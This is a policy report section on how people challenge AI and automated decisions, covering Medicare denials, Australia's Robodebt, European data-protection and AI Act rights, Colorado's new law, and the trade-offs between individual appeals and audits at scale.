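The findings on perceived fairness probably carry over to a refused loan, since Yurrita and colleagues asked participants about one. An appeal had about the same effect whether Kim, the fictional applicant, wanted to buy a house or go on holiday. But participants were judging a stranger's refusal, and 60% of them had a university degree. Someone who needs the money for rent may care much more about winning the appeal than about how fair the process seemed.

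The Reddit results are a weaker guide to appeals over benefits. A banned user of r/pics could still look at the pictures, so they lost little by giving up. Atreja and colleagues expect more people to finish the form on platforms where a ban shuts them out completely, and a person refused a benefit has an even stronger reason to persist. But that person may also be ill, short of time or unable to get the documents. Results from a five-minute form don't show which effect would be larger, and a filter that loses half of the successful appeals would do far more harm to people claiming benefits than to users of a picture forum.

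The tests of language models are closer in subject, since Yao's requests included retail banking and Du's reviewers had to check documents. But both depend on conditions that many applicants lack. Yao's models could compare each request with written criteria, which a lender's credit score may not come with. Du's sellers ran businesses and could be expected to have invoices, whereas a casual worker often has no documents to prove last year's income. A reviewer that kept asking for more information would in effect refuse that worker.

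Help with an appeal may matter more than the design of the form. Lawyers at SFLC.in got a YouTube channel restored in four days after its owner had tried and failed for three months. *Contestability on the Margins*, on algorithmic decisions in public services, recommends giving more money to the intermediaries who help applicants and involving them in how agencies build the tools. It suggests that agencies ask applicants whether they want to be connected with someone, instead of just listing a phone number, and that algorithms request missing information, which could prevent some refusals. Under these proposals, agencies would take on the extra effort that the Reddit form required of users.

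## Records of challenges to AI and automated decisions

Platform appeals begin with a decision about a post or an account. AI also harms people when nobody has decided anything about them, and in those cases a reviewer has nothing to reverse.

### Four kinds of harm

| Harm | Examples | Is there a decision to appeal? | What a complaint can achieve |
|---|---|---|---|
| A decision about a person | A refused loan, benefit, insurance claim or job; a banned account | Yes | A second look, reasons, reversal |
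| AI content about a person | A deepfake; a chatbot's false statement | Only after someone asks a company to act and it refuses | Removal of known copies, or a block on certain answers |
| Injury from using a system | Dangerous or costly advice from a chatbot | No | A report of the incident; money usually takes a legal claim |
| Diffuse harm | A small bias spread over thousands of applicants; fakes that make people doubt real news | No | Very little, since no one person can show a loss |

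The spice seller's suspension is like the refused loans because a company made a decision about her, presumably keeps a record of it and can undo it. A woman shown in a deepfake can appeal only after she reports the video and the platform leaves it up. The AI videos that the Oversight Board ordered Meta to remove became cases this way. Someone hurt by a chatbot's advice can complain, but the company can't take the advice back.

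Some harms fit two rows. A hiring program that scores older applicants slightly lower makes a decision about each of them. Each can ask for a review, but the bias shows only in the combined results across applicants.

### Refused medical care in the United States

About 35 million Americans get Medicare, the public health insurance for older and some disabled people, through private insurers under Medicare Advantage. The insurers require approval before many treatments. In 2024 they decided nearly 53 million requests for approval and refused 4.1 million wholly or partly, according to the American Hospital Association's *MA insurers made 53 million prior authorization determinations in 2024*, which summarises an analysis by the health research group KFF. That analysis, *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024*, reports that patients and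 doctors appealed 11.5% of the refusals, up from 7.5% in 2019. The insurers wholly or partly overturned 80.7% of those appealed.

That makes about 470,000 appeals, of which about 380,000 succeeded, and leaves 3.6 million refusals that nobody challenged. If only one in five of those was wrong, about 725,000 wrong refusals went unchallenged, nearly twice the number of successful appeals. The true share is unknown, for the same reason that a platform's reversal rate doesn't show its error rate. Some successful appeals also don't correct a mistake. For example, an insurer may refuse a request that lacks a scan and approve it once the doctor sends one.

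In 2025, insurers refused 12% of standard (non-urgent) requests and overturned 67% of the refusals that were appealed, according to KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain*. Insurers in Medicaid, the programme for people on low incomes, overturned 47%. The fall from 81% to 67% is not evidence of better first decisions, because the 2025 figures come from metrics that insurers publish themselves under a new federal rule.

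These counts don't record whether software took part in a refusal, so nobody can compare appeals by patients whom an algorithm assessed with appeals by other patients. Most of what is known about the algorithms comes from lawsuits and investigators. In November 2023 the families of two deceased patients sued UnitedHealth, the largest of the insurers, over nH Predict, a program that estimates how long a patient will need nursing care by comparing them with past patients. The complaint alleges that the program has an error rate above 90%, based on the share of appealed refusals that insurers or judges reversed, and that only about 0.2% of patients appeal. If both figures are right, appeals have shown fewer than two refusals in a thousand to be wrong, and they don't show how many of the rest were. UnitedHealth says the program guides carers and doesn't decide coverage. In February 2025 a federal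 judge let the claims for breach of contract and breach of good faith go ahead.

A US Senate subcommittee reported in October 2024 that UnitedHealthcare's refusal rate for care after a hospital stay rose from 10.9% in 2020 to 22.7% in 2022, while the company was automating parts of the process. The timing fits the families' account, but the pandemic also disrupted both years. The health department's inspector general has since compared 19 insurers, which refused 12% of requests for skilled nursing facilities in June 2024, with rates from 0.4% to 23%, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Medicare Advantage Denied Millions of Prior Authorizations Last Year* (2026). The three largest insurers refused more than most of their peers. Patients would have to differ enormously between insurers to explain that range, so the insurers' own practices probably matter a good deal, whether software or staff apply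 them.

Since 2024, federal rules have required these insurers to judge medical necessity on the patient's own circumstances, so they can't base a refusal on an algorithm that ignores those circumstances. A patient who suspects a breach can file an ordinary appeal, but it reviews only whether she needs the care, not how the insurer made its decision.

### Robodebt: thousands of corrections and no correction

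Between 2015 and 2019 the Australian government used a scheme now known as Robodebt to claim back welfare payments. Benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight, but the software took a person's income for the whole year from tax records and spread it evenly. The scheme applied this faulty calculation at scale and used no machine learning.

Suppose a man earns A$26,000 between July and December, loses his job, and correctly reports no income while he claims benefits from January to June. The software divides A$26,000 by 26 fortnights, assigns A$1,000 to each, including the 13 when he had no work, and then calculates a debt. To clear it, he has to find payslips that may be years old.

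Many of the people who challenged these debts won. When someone produced payslips, officials recalculated that person's debt, often reducing it sharply or to zero, but kept averaging everyone else's income. Because officials could settle each challenge by correcting a figure, nobody had to consider whether averaging was lawful.

In March 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, held that averaged income could not prove a debt, and he decided further cases the same way. The tribunal didn't publish decisions at that level. The government could have appealed to the next level, which did publish, but it accepted the result for each claimant instead, so people who got letters later had no way to learn of the rulings. The government did not renew Carney's appointment when it ended that September, after nearly 40 years on the tribunal and its predecessors.

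Madeleine Masterton sued the Australian government over a welfare debt in February 2019. The government then recalculated the debt to zero, which left her with little to sue over. Victoria Legal Aid, which represented her, brought a second case for Deanna Amato. In November 2019 the government conceded that Amato's debt had no lawful basis, and it stopped relying on income averaging alone to raise debts.

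A class action then covered everyone affected. When the Federal Court approved the settlement in June 2021, it found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and collected A$751 million from 381,000 of them. In 2023 a royal commission reported that government lawyers had warned as early as 2014 that the method would require a change in the law. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation.

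Australia had internal review, a tribunal outside the department and an ombudsman, who examined the scheme in 2017 but did not settle whether it was legal. By the measures that apply to platforms, the system would have looked respectable, since the tribunal reversed wrong debts and the department complied. But nobody published the rulings, had a duty to apply them to other people in the same position, or had the job of counting how often the same argument won. YouTube's restoration of the Indian channel after SFLC.in appealed had the same weakness, since it helped only one user.

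Publishing records of challenges would not always have been enough to secure redress. In the Netherlands, the tax authority wrongly pursued thousands of families over childcare benefits, using risk-scoring software to select some of them. Families appealed up to the highest administrative court, which for years endorsed the authority's rule that a family lost the whole benefit over a small error. The court changed its position in October 2019, after lawyers, journalists and members of parliament had taken up the cases. The government later offered each wronged family €30,000.

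### Drivers and borrowers under European data law

Since 2018, Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has restricted decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Where the law allows such a decision under a contract or with consent, the person can ask for human intervention, express their point of view and contest the result. Article 15 entitles them to meaningful information about the logic involved.

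Nobody publishes totals for these challenges, as platforms must for complaints, so the record consists of court cases.

| Court | Who complained | What the court decided |
|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam District Court, March 2021 | Drivers for the ride-hailing company Ola | Ola had imposed fare deductions by software alone and had to explain how |
| Amsterdam Court of Appeal, April 2023 | Drivers whom Uber had removed for alleged fraud | The human checks that Uber described were little more than symbolic, and Uber had to explain the decisions |
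| EU Court of Justice, December 2023 | A German refused a loan after a poor score from SCHUFA, a credit agency | The score is itself an automated decision if the lender relies on it heavily |
| EU Court of Justice, February 2025 | An Austrian refused a mobile phone contract after a check by Dun & Bradstreet | She has a right to an explanation of how the result came about |

The Uber ruling is relevant to every system that promises a human reviewer. Uber said that its staff had looked at the fraud cases, and the court asked what those staff could have changed. A European court could ask the same question about the staff who supervise a platform's answers to complaints.

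In the Austrian case, the credit agency refused the customer's request, partly on trade secret grounds. According to *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from BEUC, the federation of European consumer organisations, the Court required a concise and intelligible account of the procedure and principles behind the actual result, and a formula would not be enough. A company that claims trade secrecy must give the protected material to the regulator or the court, which weighs the company's interests against the customer's.

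These claimants mostly won information, such as an explanation for a refused phone contract rather than the contract itself, and the drivers had to go back to court to get even that. In October 2023 the Amsterdam District Court ordered Uber to pay €584,000 in penalties because it had not carried out the appeal court's order. All of the cases took years and needed the backing of a union, a campaign group or a determined individual. They are good evidence of what the law requires, but not of what happens to an ordinary refused borrower, who probably never asks for an explanation.

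### False statements and bad advice

Complaints about what a chatbot says have produced fewer results. In March 2025 noyb, a privacy group in Vienna, complained to the Norwegian data protection authority on behalf of Arve Hjalmar Holmen, whom ChatGPT had falsely described as the murderer of two of his children. By then ChatGPT could search the web and no longer repeated the story, though noyb argued that the false data might remain in the model. According to noyb, OpenAI had told an earlier complainant that it could block answers about a person but could not correct a single wrong fact. A developer's promise that a chatbot won't repeat a false claim is also harder to verify than the restoration of a post on a platform, because the chatbot's answer may change with the wording of the question.

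Most American defamation suits over AI output have not led to rulings for the claimant. The radio host Mark Walters sued OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that Walters had been accused of embezzlement. A Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI in May 2025, partly because the journalist hadn't believed the answer and Walters had shown no loss.

The cheapest recorded success for someone harmed by AI advice came from an online small claims tribunal. Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told Jake Moffatt that he could claim a bereavement fare after his trip. In February 2024 the Civil Resolution Tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to pay him about C$812. He had a screenshot and could point to a price difference, and the airline had clearly offered him the chatbot.

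More serious injuries go to ordinary courts. Megan Garcia sued the chatbot company Character.AI and Google after her 14-year-old son took his own life, and in January 2026 the companies agreed to settle. A settlement compensates a family without a finding about what the product did wrong. An internal complaint can still serve as a warning if the operator believes it. A user reported that Tessa, a chatbot run by the US National Eating Disorders Association, had given harmful advice. An executive of the association accused her of lying, then deleted the comment and retracted it.

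### Rights on offer in December 2026

New laws add rights to complain about AI, though few of them yet help a person who has been refused something.

| Right | Status on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|
| EU: complain to a regulator about a breach of the AI Act (Article 85) | Applies since 2 August 2026 |
| EU: get an explanation of a decision based on a high-risk AI system (Article 86) | Formally applies since 2 August 2026, but the rules that classify systems as high-risk wait until 2 December 2027 |
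| EU: ban on AI systems that make sexual images of people without consent | Applies since 2 December 2026 |
| Colorado: explanation, correction and human review | Due on 1 January 2027 |
| India: labels and faster removal for AI-generated content | In force since 20 February 2026 |

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act lets a person obtain "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" and the main elements of a decision from the organisation that made it. According to the European Commission's *Article 86*, this applies to decisions based on the output of high-risk systems listed in an annex, if they have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The list includes systems for hiring, credit scoring and public benefits. It does not mention account suspensions, so the seller would have to rely on the Digital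 Services Act to get reasons.

In July 2026 the European Union adopted the Digital Omnibus on AI, amendments that delayed most duties for high-risk systems but did not change Articles 85 and 86. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* notes that the delay also covers the rules on which systems count as high-risk. An applicant refused a job today could argue that Article 86 already applies because the list it refers to exists. The employer could answer that no system is legally high-risk before December 2027. The amendments don't resolve this question.

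Another clause, which may matter for longer, applies the Act to operators of high-risk systems already on the market before that date only if the design changes significantly afterwards. Read literally, this exempts an unchanged hiring program from Article 86 indefinitely. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) explains that suppliers can even keep selling copies of the same model. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless, so a benefits claimant will eventually be better placed than a job applicant.

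Article 86 also applies only where EU law does not already provide the explanation. The GDPR provides it for decisions made by software alone and, since the SCHUFA ruling, for scores that a lender relies on. That leaves Article 86 with cases where a person decides with a system's help. An essay from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms in public life, argues that the right may have limited practical effect because the older GDPR right overshadows it. But many employers and agencies keep a person involved in decisions, so the remaining cases could be numerous.

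Article 85 of the EU AI Act lets anyone with grounds to suspect a breach of the Act complain to a market surveillance authority, the kind of regulator that checks product safety. According to Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties*, the authority takes complaints into account in its surveillance work and handles them under its own procedures. It does not have to decide the complainant's case, so a complaint under Article 85 can inform systemic review but offers no individual redress.

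The Commission's AI Office handles complaints about AI built into very large platforms and about systems whose maker also built the underlying general-purpose model, with some exceptions. It can inspect premises, order a company to preserve its data and impose fines, and it must publish its decisions on non-compliance. PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* reports that the Office's complaint form asks for the country and a detailed description of the breach, and that the Office may refer a complaint to a national authority. Other complaints go to national authorities, which some countries had not yet appointed when the Future of Privacy Forum checked after the amendments. Only five countries had a contact point with final confirmation on the Commission's list.

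BEUC wants official guidelines to join the two articles into one route, so that people first get an explanation and can then complain if it suggests a breach. It also wants companies to explain decisions without being asked, and to give reasons within a fixed time if they refuse to explain. BEUC campaigned for Article 86 and has an interest in a broad reading of it, but it is right that the explanation should come first, because a person can't describe a breach in detail without knowing what the system did.

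The EU's new ban on sexual deepfakes prohibits AI providers from offering a system meant for making such images, or one that foreseeably and repeatably makes them because it lacks reasonable safeguards, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. Victims can report the tool under Article 85, but they still have to ask each platform to remove images already circulating. In the United States, the Take It Down Act has required platforms since May 2026 to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request.

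In 2024 Colorado passed the first broad US state law on AI decisions, which included a right to appeal an adverse decision to a human where technically feasible. The law never took effect. On 14 May 2026 the governor signed a replacement, which, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026), replaces duties on high-risk systems with notices and individual rights. Its start date of 1 January 2027 depends on a lawsuit by x.AI, Elon Musk's AI company, and, according to Skadden's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act* (2026), on whether the state attorney general finishes the detailed rules in time.

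The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* covers decisions about education, jobs, housing, lending, insurance, health care and public benefits. An organisation must give notice that it uses automated technology to influence these decisions. If the result is adverse, the organisation has 30 days to describe the decision and the technology's part in it in plain language. The person affected can then correct wrong data and ask for "meaningful human review".

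Colorado defines that review unusually well. The reviewer must have the authority to override the decision and training for the task, must consider the available primary evidence, and must not "default to the system output". In the study of e-commerce sellers, expert reviewers succeeded by looking at evidence beyond the first file, and Colorado's wording at least encourages this. But an organisation owes the review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", and an employer that rejects 50,000 applicants a year will presumably argue that reviewing them would not be. The right of correction also excludes opinions, predictions and scores, so an applicant can correct a wrong salary but can't demand a different score.

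Colorado's law doesn't cover content moderation or fraud prevention, so it wouldn't help the seller in Pune even if she lived in Denver. Individuals can't sue under it. Only the attorney general can enforce it, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation, and until 2030 must usually first give the organisation 60 days to fix the problem, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*.

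From 1 January 2027, rules that California's privacy regulator adopted in 2025 require businesses to let people opt out of automated technology in significant decisions. One way for a business to avoid offering the opt-out is to let people appeal to a person who can overturn the result.

India's February 2026 amendment to the IT Rules covers content, not automated decisions. It defines synthetically generated information as audio or visual material that software has created or altered so that it passes for a real person or event. The definition excludes ordinary editing, such as colour correction. Services that generate synthetic material must label it prominently and, where technically feasible, embed a permanent identifier. The largest platforms must ask users to declare whether a post is synthetic, use technical measures to check the answer, and label synthetic posts.

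The two-hour deadline for intimate or impersonating images is the main gain for a person shown in a deepfake. Platforms must also warn users that a victim may, under applicable law, learn who made unlawful material. The definition doesn't cover text, so a chatbot's false written statement about someone needs no label, and that person must rely on defamation law or an ordinary complaint.

India's labelling duty will itself create decisions that people can challenge. If a platform's checker labels a genuine photograph of police violence as AI-made, the photographer can complain to the grievance officer and then appeal to a committee. But India has no counterpart to Article 22 of the GDPR, and these rules do not help a borrower whose loan application is rejected by software.

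### Finding out that AI was involved

People can't use a right to challenge an automated decision if they don't know one was made. In February 2017, police in Pittsburgh began using software that predicted where crime would happen, and the public learned of it in October 2018 from a paper by university researchers. During those 20 months, people stopped on a flagged street would not have known there was a prediction to question.

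Rejected job applicants may also have little evidence that software discriminated against them. According to the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the tutoring company iTutorGroup programmed its recruitment software to reject women aged 55 or older and men aged 60 or older. It turned away more than 200 qualified people, and settled for $365,000 in 2023. The practice came to light after one rejected applicant applied again with a later date of birth and got an interview. Few applicants would think to do that, and the others had only a rejection, which is the normal result of applying for a job.

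Colorado's notice requirement would help here, although a prominent public posting satisfies it, and people tend not to read those. The AI Act also requires organisations to tell people when a high-risk system helps make decisions about them, but that duty is among those postponed to December 2027. Until then, someone in Europe may have a right to an explanation of a decision without anyone being obliged to tell them that a system was involved.

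### Proving harm

People who know that software was used in a decision about them may still lack the evidence to challenge it. Teachers in Houston learned that an algorithm had rated them poorly and that the rating could cost them their jobs, but they could not check their scores because the developer, the SAS Institute, treated the method as a trade secret. In 2017 a federal judge let their claim of unfair procedure go to trial, partly because they had no meaningful way to verify the scores, and the school district settled.

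Bias is even harder to detect, because a single refusal can't reveal it. Suppose a lender's system refuses 30% of women and 25% of equally qualified men. Refused women see only their own refusals, and five in six of them would also have been refused at the men's rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting the gap at the usual 5% significance level, an investigator would need the results of about 1,250 women and 1,250 men, which the lender has but a complainant does not.

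In 2019 the software developer David Heinemeier Hansson complained publicly that the Apple Card had given him 20 times his wife's credit limit, though they filed joint tax returns, and that no appeal had worked. New York's financial regulator then examined data on nearly 400,000 applicants and in 2021 reported no unlawful discrimination against women. It also criticised the card's customer service and lack of transparency. Customers could notice a strange result, but an appeal could not have shown whether the system was biased, because that required examining the whole set of decisions.

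### Finding who is responsible

An automated decision usually involves several companies. In the Austrian case, the phone operator refused the contract, but Dun & Bradstreet produced the score. If only the final refusal counts as the decision, the operator can say it only followed a score it can't explain, and the credit agency can say it decided nothing. In the SCHUFA case, the Court of Justice closed this gap for scores that lenders rely on heavily by treating the production of such a score as a decision in itself. Air Canada made a bolder argument, suggesting that its chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held the airline responsible for everything on its website.

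Colorado's law requires developers to tell the organisations that use their systems about intended uses, known limitations and the kinds of training data. A developer that withholds something must say so. The organisations using the systems must answer to the consumer, who therefore has one organisation to contact, though its answer can be no better than the information the developer has passed on.

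In February 2025, the European Commission announced that it would withdraw a planned EU law on AI liability, which would have let courts order disclosure of evidence and presume a causal link where a company had broken its duties. A revised Product Liability Directive remains and covers software in products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person need not prove that the maker was careless, and if the maker fails to disclose relevant evidence when a court orders it, the court presumes that the product was defective. The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property or data, so it could help the family of someone harmed by a chatbot but not a person whose loss is a refused loan.

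## Which forms of redress could handle AI decisions at scale

People exercise most of these legal rights individually. Scholars disagree about whether individual rights can hold a company accountable when its software makes millions of decisions, and the platforms' record helps test their arguments.

### A right for each person

In *The Right to Contest AI*, Kaminski and Urban (2021) argue that people should be able to challenge decisions that significantly affect them, including those made by a company's software. American proposals at the time relied mainly on supervising whole systems through audits and impact assessments. Kaminski and Urban also want an individual right, like the one in Europe's GDPR. They model it on due process, the legal tradition that entitles people to notice and a hearing when the state takes something from them.

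A hearing corrects mistakes and also treats the person as someone who deserves an answer. The experiment on hiring systems supports this, since job seekers valued an appeal about equally whether the system made many mistakes or few.

Kaminski and Urban also compare existing procedures, which vary in how precise their rules are and in whether they give people any entitlement beyond a hearing. Article 22 of the GDPR lets people contest an automated decision but doesn't define a proper review. The US Fair Credit Billing Act, which covers disputed credit card charges, is much more precise. It sets deadlines for the card company's reply and stops the company from collecting the disputed amount until it has investigated.

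### The case against relying on appeals

In *Content Moderation as Systems Thinking*, Douek (2022) argues that giving social media users more appeal rights produces "accountability theater". Platforms determine most outcomes before anyone posts, by deciding how sensitive to make their moderation software and what to amplify. An appeal reviews one outcome without changing those decisions.

Douek gave more reasons in an interview with Hendrix (2022) for *The Sunday Show*. Some error is certain at this scale, so the useful question is which kind to prefer. Early in the pandemic, for example, Facebook's ban on mask advertisements also hit volunteers who were sewing masks, but a looser ban would have let through more counterfeits. The people who appeal are also an arbitrary group. At one point, the Oversight Board received 20 appeals from users who had lost their own posts for every one from a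 user who wanted someone else's post removed. Douek saw no reason to think Facebook was 20 times worse at removing posts than at leaving them up. She also wanted to see data behind the common assumption that human reviewers are more accurate than software.

Her alternatives include audits, annual plans that regulators can check, and separation between the staff who enforce the rules and those who lobby governments or pursue growth. Gillis and Simons make a related argument about the GDPR. They want organisations to justify their systems as a whole, and think the debate has focused too much on explaining models to isolated individuals.

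The 20-to-1 ratio has not held everywhere. At Appeals Centre Europe, disputes about posts that platforms left up outnumbered disputes about removed posts by more than two to one, largely because campaign groups file in bulk. The pool of appellants is still arbitrary, but a system's designers can change who appeals.

Klonick (2023), in *Of Systems Thinking and Straw Men*, replies that Douek has set up a false choice between individual cases and the system. She writes that scholars had described moderation as a system for two decades, and that nobody can understand that system without the individual cases that are part of it. She worries that dismissing appeals could undo protections that advocates fought to win, and that Douek's proposed agency would give the government control over the least visible parts of moderation. Klonick wrote one of the works that Douek criticises, so she is partly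 defending herself. But the choice does look false, because Douek accepts that individual errors can warn of a systemic failure, and Kaminski and Urban accept audits.

Scholars disagree about the drawbacks of giving every user a right to appeal and whether it distracts regulators. Douek points out that Facebook and YouTube support such rights, which suit them because appeals keep regulators away from product design. On the other side, the law professor Ari Waldman, who reviewed her article for Jotwell, a site where legal scholars discuss new work, warns that systemic compliance can also be just for show, with managers producing plans and reports that change little.

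Douek's argument was about speech, and two parts of it are weaker for decisions about loans or benefits. She holds that the US constitution prevents the government from telling a platform what error rate to meet, but a regulator faces no such barrier with a lender. She also doubts the value of an appeal six months after a post, when the world has moved on, but an appeal that late can still help someone who was denied a loan or benefit and still can't pay the rent.

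### A lender with ten million decisions

A hypothetical lender's AI makes 10 million decisions a year and gets 3% of them wrong. Suppose, for simplicity, that the AI refuses 4 million applications and that all 300,000 errors are refusals of people who met the lender's criteria. If 2% of those people appeal, reviewers hear 6,000 of the 300,000 errors. Correctly refused applicants will appeal too, and if they do so a quarter as often, they add 18,500 appeals.

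At an hour per case, the 24,500 appeals would take about 15 full-time reviewers (1,600 hours a year each), which a lender of this size could easily afford. The problem at this appeal rate is that 294,000 wronged people never appeal, and faster review would not help them. Publicity might help, but even if five times as many people in both groups appealed, 77 reviewers would correct 30,000 errors, only a tenth of the total. Software that filed an appeal for everyone the lender refused would produce 4 million appeals, enough work for 2,500 reviewers.

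Now suppose that an auditor draws 2,000 of the 10 million decisions at random and re-examines each one. The auditor should find about 60 errors. The margin of error, at the usual 95% confidence level, is

1.96 × √(0.03 × 0.97 / 2,000) ≈ 0.0075,

or 0.75 percentage points either way, so the auditor can tell the regulator that between roughly 225,000 and 375,000 people were wrongly refused. Sampling only the refusals would narrow that range to between about 254,000 and 346,000 for the same 2,000 hours of work.

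An audit that stops there has helped only the 60 people in the sample. Whether it can help others depends on whether the errors share causes. Suppose the software had read a weekly wage as a monthly one in 24 of the 60 cases. That would imply about 120,000 such refusals a year, give or take 48,000. The lender could search its records for every refused applicant with a weekly wage, rerun the applications with the right figure and have staff check 2,000 of the results.

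| What the lender does | Reviewer hours | Wrong refusals corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Hears 24,500 appeals | 24,500 | 6,000 (2%) |
| Audits 2,000 decisions and corrects only those | 2,000 | About 60 |
| Audits 2,000 decisions, then reopens every case with the wage error | 4,000 | About 120,000 (40%) |
| Reviews every refusal | 4,000,000 | 300,000 |

The third row looks so good because, in the example, 40% of the errors share one cause that software can search for. If every error had its own cause, the auditor would learn only the error rate.

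Appeals are better than random sampling at revealing rare faults. Suppose the software loses the credit history of people who have changed their surname, and this leads to 500 wrong refusals a year. The chance that a random sample of 2,000 decisions includes even one of them is about one in ten. At a 2% appeal rate, about ten of the 500 refusals would be appealed, and a reviewer who recorded the cause of each mistake could spot the pattern. Landau, Dempsey and colleagues (2024) make the general point in *Challenging the Machine* that individual challenges can uncover systemic errors. The best reply to Douek's complaint that appellants are an arbitrary group is that their appeals can still show what causes errors, even though they are a poor sample for estimating the error rate.

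Auditors also make mistakes. If they wrongly fault 2% of the correct decisions, the measured error rate rises from 3% to almost 5%, and a regulator would overestimate the number of people the lender had wronged by nearly 200,000. A second auditor should therefore check every decision that the first one faults.

It is also hard to say what counts as a mistake in a loan refusal, because nobody can observe whether the applicant would have repaid. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) identifies three kinds of evidence that could justify overturning a refusal: wrong information about the person, relevant facts that the system ignored, and conflicting predictions from other models that are just as well supported. An applicant can supply evidence of the first two kinds, such as a payslip or proof of ten years' rent paid on time. Only the lender, or an auditor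 with access to its data, could build the other models and find that, for example, half of them would have approved the loan.

### Letting software hear the appeal first

The cheapest way to handle more appeals is to let software decide them. The EU's Digital Services Act bars platforms from deciding complaints by automated means alone. Rachel Griffin and Erik Stallman argue in *A Systemic Approach to Implementing the DSA's Human-in-the-Loop Requirement* (Verfassungsblog, 2024) that this does not require a person to read every complaint. They rely on a recital, an explanatory passage in the Act, which makes complaint "systems" subject to human review. Their reading is possible but strained, because the article that sets this rule refers to decisions on complaints, and a rejection that no employee has seen looks like a decision by automated means alone.

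Griffin and Stallman's practical argument is stronger. In three months YouTube removed 9 million videos and 1.16 billion comments, and moderators who work to tight quotas tend to approve whatever the software decided. They would rather have a smaller, better-paid staff study representative samples and use the results to improve the software. They would still let people who lose a whole account talk to a human, which would cover the spice seller in Pune but not someone with one hidden comment.

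To be cautious, the lender could let software grant appeals but leave every rejection to a person. If the software could confirm from payroll records that 4,000 of the 6,000 wrongly refused appellants were right, staff would still have to read the other 20,500 files, 84% of the total, because most appeals come from people the lender refused correctly.

To save much more staff time, the software has to reject people too, perhaps with a right to ask for a person afterwards. If a quarter of those it turned away asked, staff would have 5,125 files to read instead of 24,500. But three-quarters of the 2,000 wronged people whom the software had missed would give up, so 1,500 people would lose a loan they should have had. The lender would save about 13 hours of staff time for each lost loan. It is plausible that most people would give up, since 70% of banned users on r/pics, a picture-sharing forum,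 dropped out when a bot asked them to fill in a form first.

The platform record suggests two safeguards. The Oversight Board pointed out that an appeal needs a different process from the one that made the first decision. If the reviewing software takes the weekly wage from the same database field, it will repeat the error. The reviewer also needs verified documents, because language models often accepted false claims that customers made after a refusal. A system that verifies evidence could still outperform a tired clerk, and later evidence supports Douek's advice not to write the superiority of human reviewers into law. In the 2026 trial on appeals by online sellers, a language model agreed with expert reviewers in about 97% of cases.

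### When the company sends nothing

Every external reviewer needs the company's file, so it also needs a rule for when the company doesn't send it. The table compares four such rules.

| If the company sends nothing | Where | Effect on the appellant | Effect on the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reviewer closes the appeal | India's committees, in at least some cases before October 2026 | The decision stands | It wins |
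| The reviewer must keep the appeal alive | India's committees since the Delhi High Court's ruling | A longer wait, with an uncertain end | It gains time |
| The appellant wins, but the ruling doesn't bind | Europe's dispute settlement bodies | A ruling that the company may ignore | It avoids scrutiny at little cost |
| The appellant wins, and the ruling binds | None of the three regimes | Reversal, whether deserved or not | It loses cases that it could have won |

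Closing the case is the worst of these rules because it rewards a company for staying silent. Europe's rule gives companies a reason to respond, but a weak one. If losing by default had serious consequences, companies would send the file and defaults would be rare, but they made up 72% of rulings at Appeals Centre Europe in the year to March 2026.

A binding default would fix that but could also cause harm. Of the lender's 24,500 appellants, 18,500 did not meet its criteria, and an automatic loan could leave them with debts they can't repay. For a suspended account, the default could be to restore it provisionally until the platform produces the post it objected to. That would give a scammer a few more days online, and the rule would need an exception for the worst cases, such as suspected child abuse.

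If a lender fails to answer an appeal about a loan, a fixed payment and a fresh decision by an employee would be a safer remedy than automatically granting the loan. American law already has a mild version of this penalty for credit cards. A card company that breaks the procedure for disputed charges loses the right to collect up to $50 of the disputed amount, even if the charge was correct. A fixed payment works only if it costs the company more than answering the appeal, and an hour of a reviewer's time may well cost more than $50.

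### Orders, penalties and fees

Whether a ruling is binding matters a good deal. Meta carries out the Oversight Board's binding rulings on posts but few of the non-binding ones from User Rights, though the Board issues far fewer rulings than User Rights does. Making rulings binding is not enough, however, because outsiders cannot tell how often platforms obey the binding rulings of India's committees.

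Hughes, who runs Appeals Centre Europe, suggests another, untested way to press platforms to comply. Article 35 of the Digital Services Act lists carrying out dispute settlement rulings as one way the largest platforms can reduce systemic risks. A regulator could therefore treat a platform's habit of ignoring rulings as evidence that it is breaching its binding duty to reduce those risks, even if individual rulings remain unenforceable.

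Penalties for disobeying orders have a more basic limit, because they apply only to cases that someone brings. Suppose a wrong refusal costs the borrower €300 in extra interest on a loan from elsewhere. The lender's 300,000 mistakes then cost its customers €90 million a year. If the lender pays only when it loses an appeal, it would have to pay €15,000 for each of the 6,000 lost cases to lose as much from its mistakes as its customers do. If it paid €95 per lost case, the fee that Appeals Centre Europe charged platforms when it opened, it would pay €570,000 a year, or about 6 cents per decision.

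Fees that rise with the number of cases a company loses would narrow the gap, but none of the three regimes has tried them. The Digital Services Act rules out a steep scale because it bars dispute settlement bodies from charging more than their costs. That limit is sensible, since a reviewer that earned more each time a company lost would have a motive to find against the company. The extra money would therefore have to go to a regulator or to a fund for people who were wronged.

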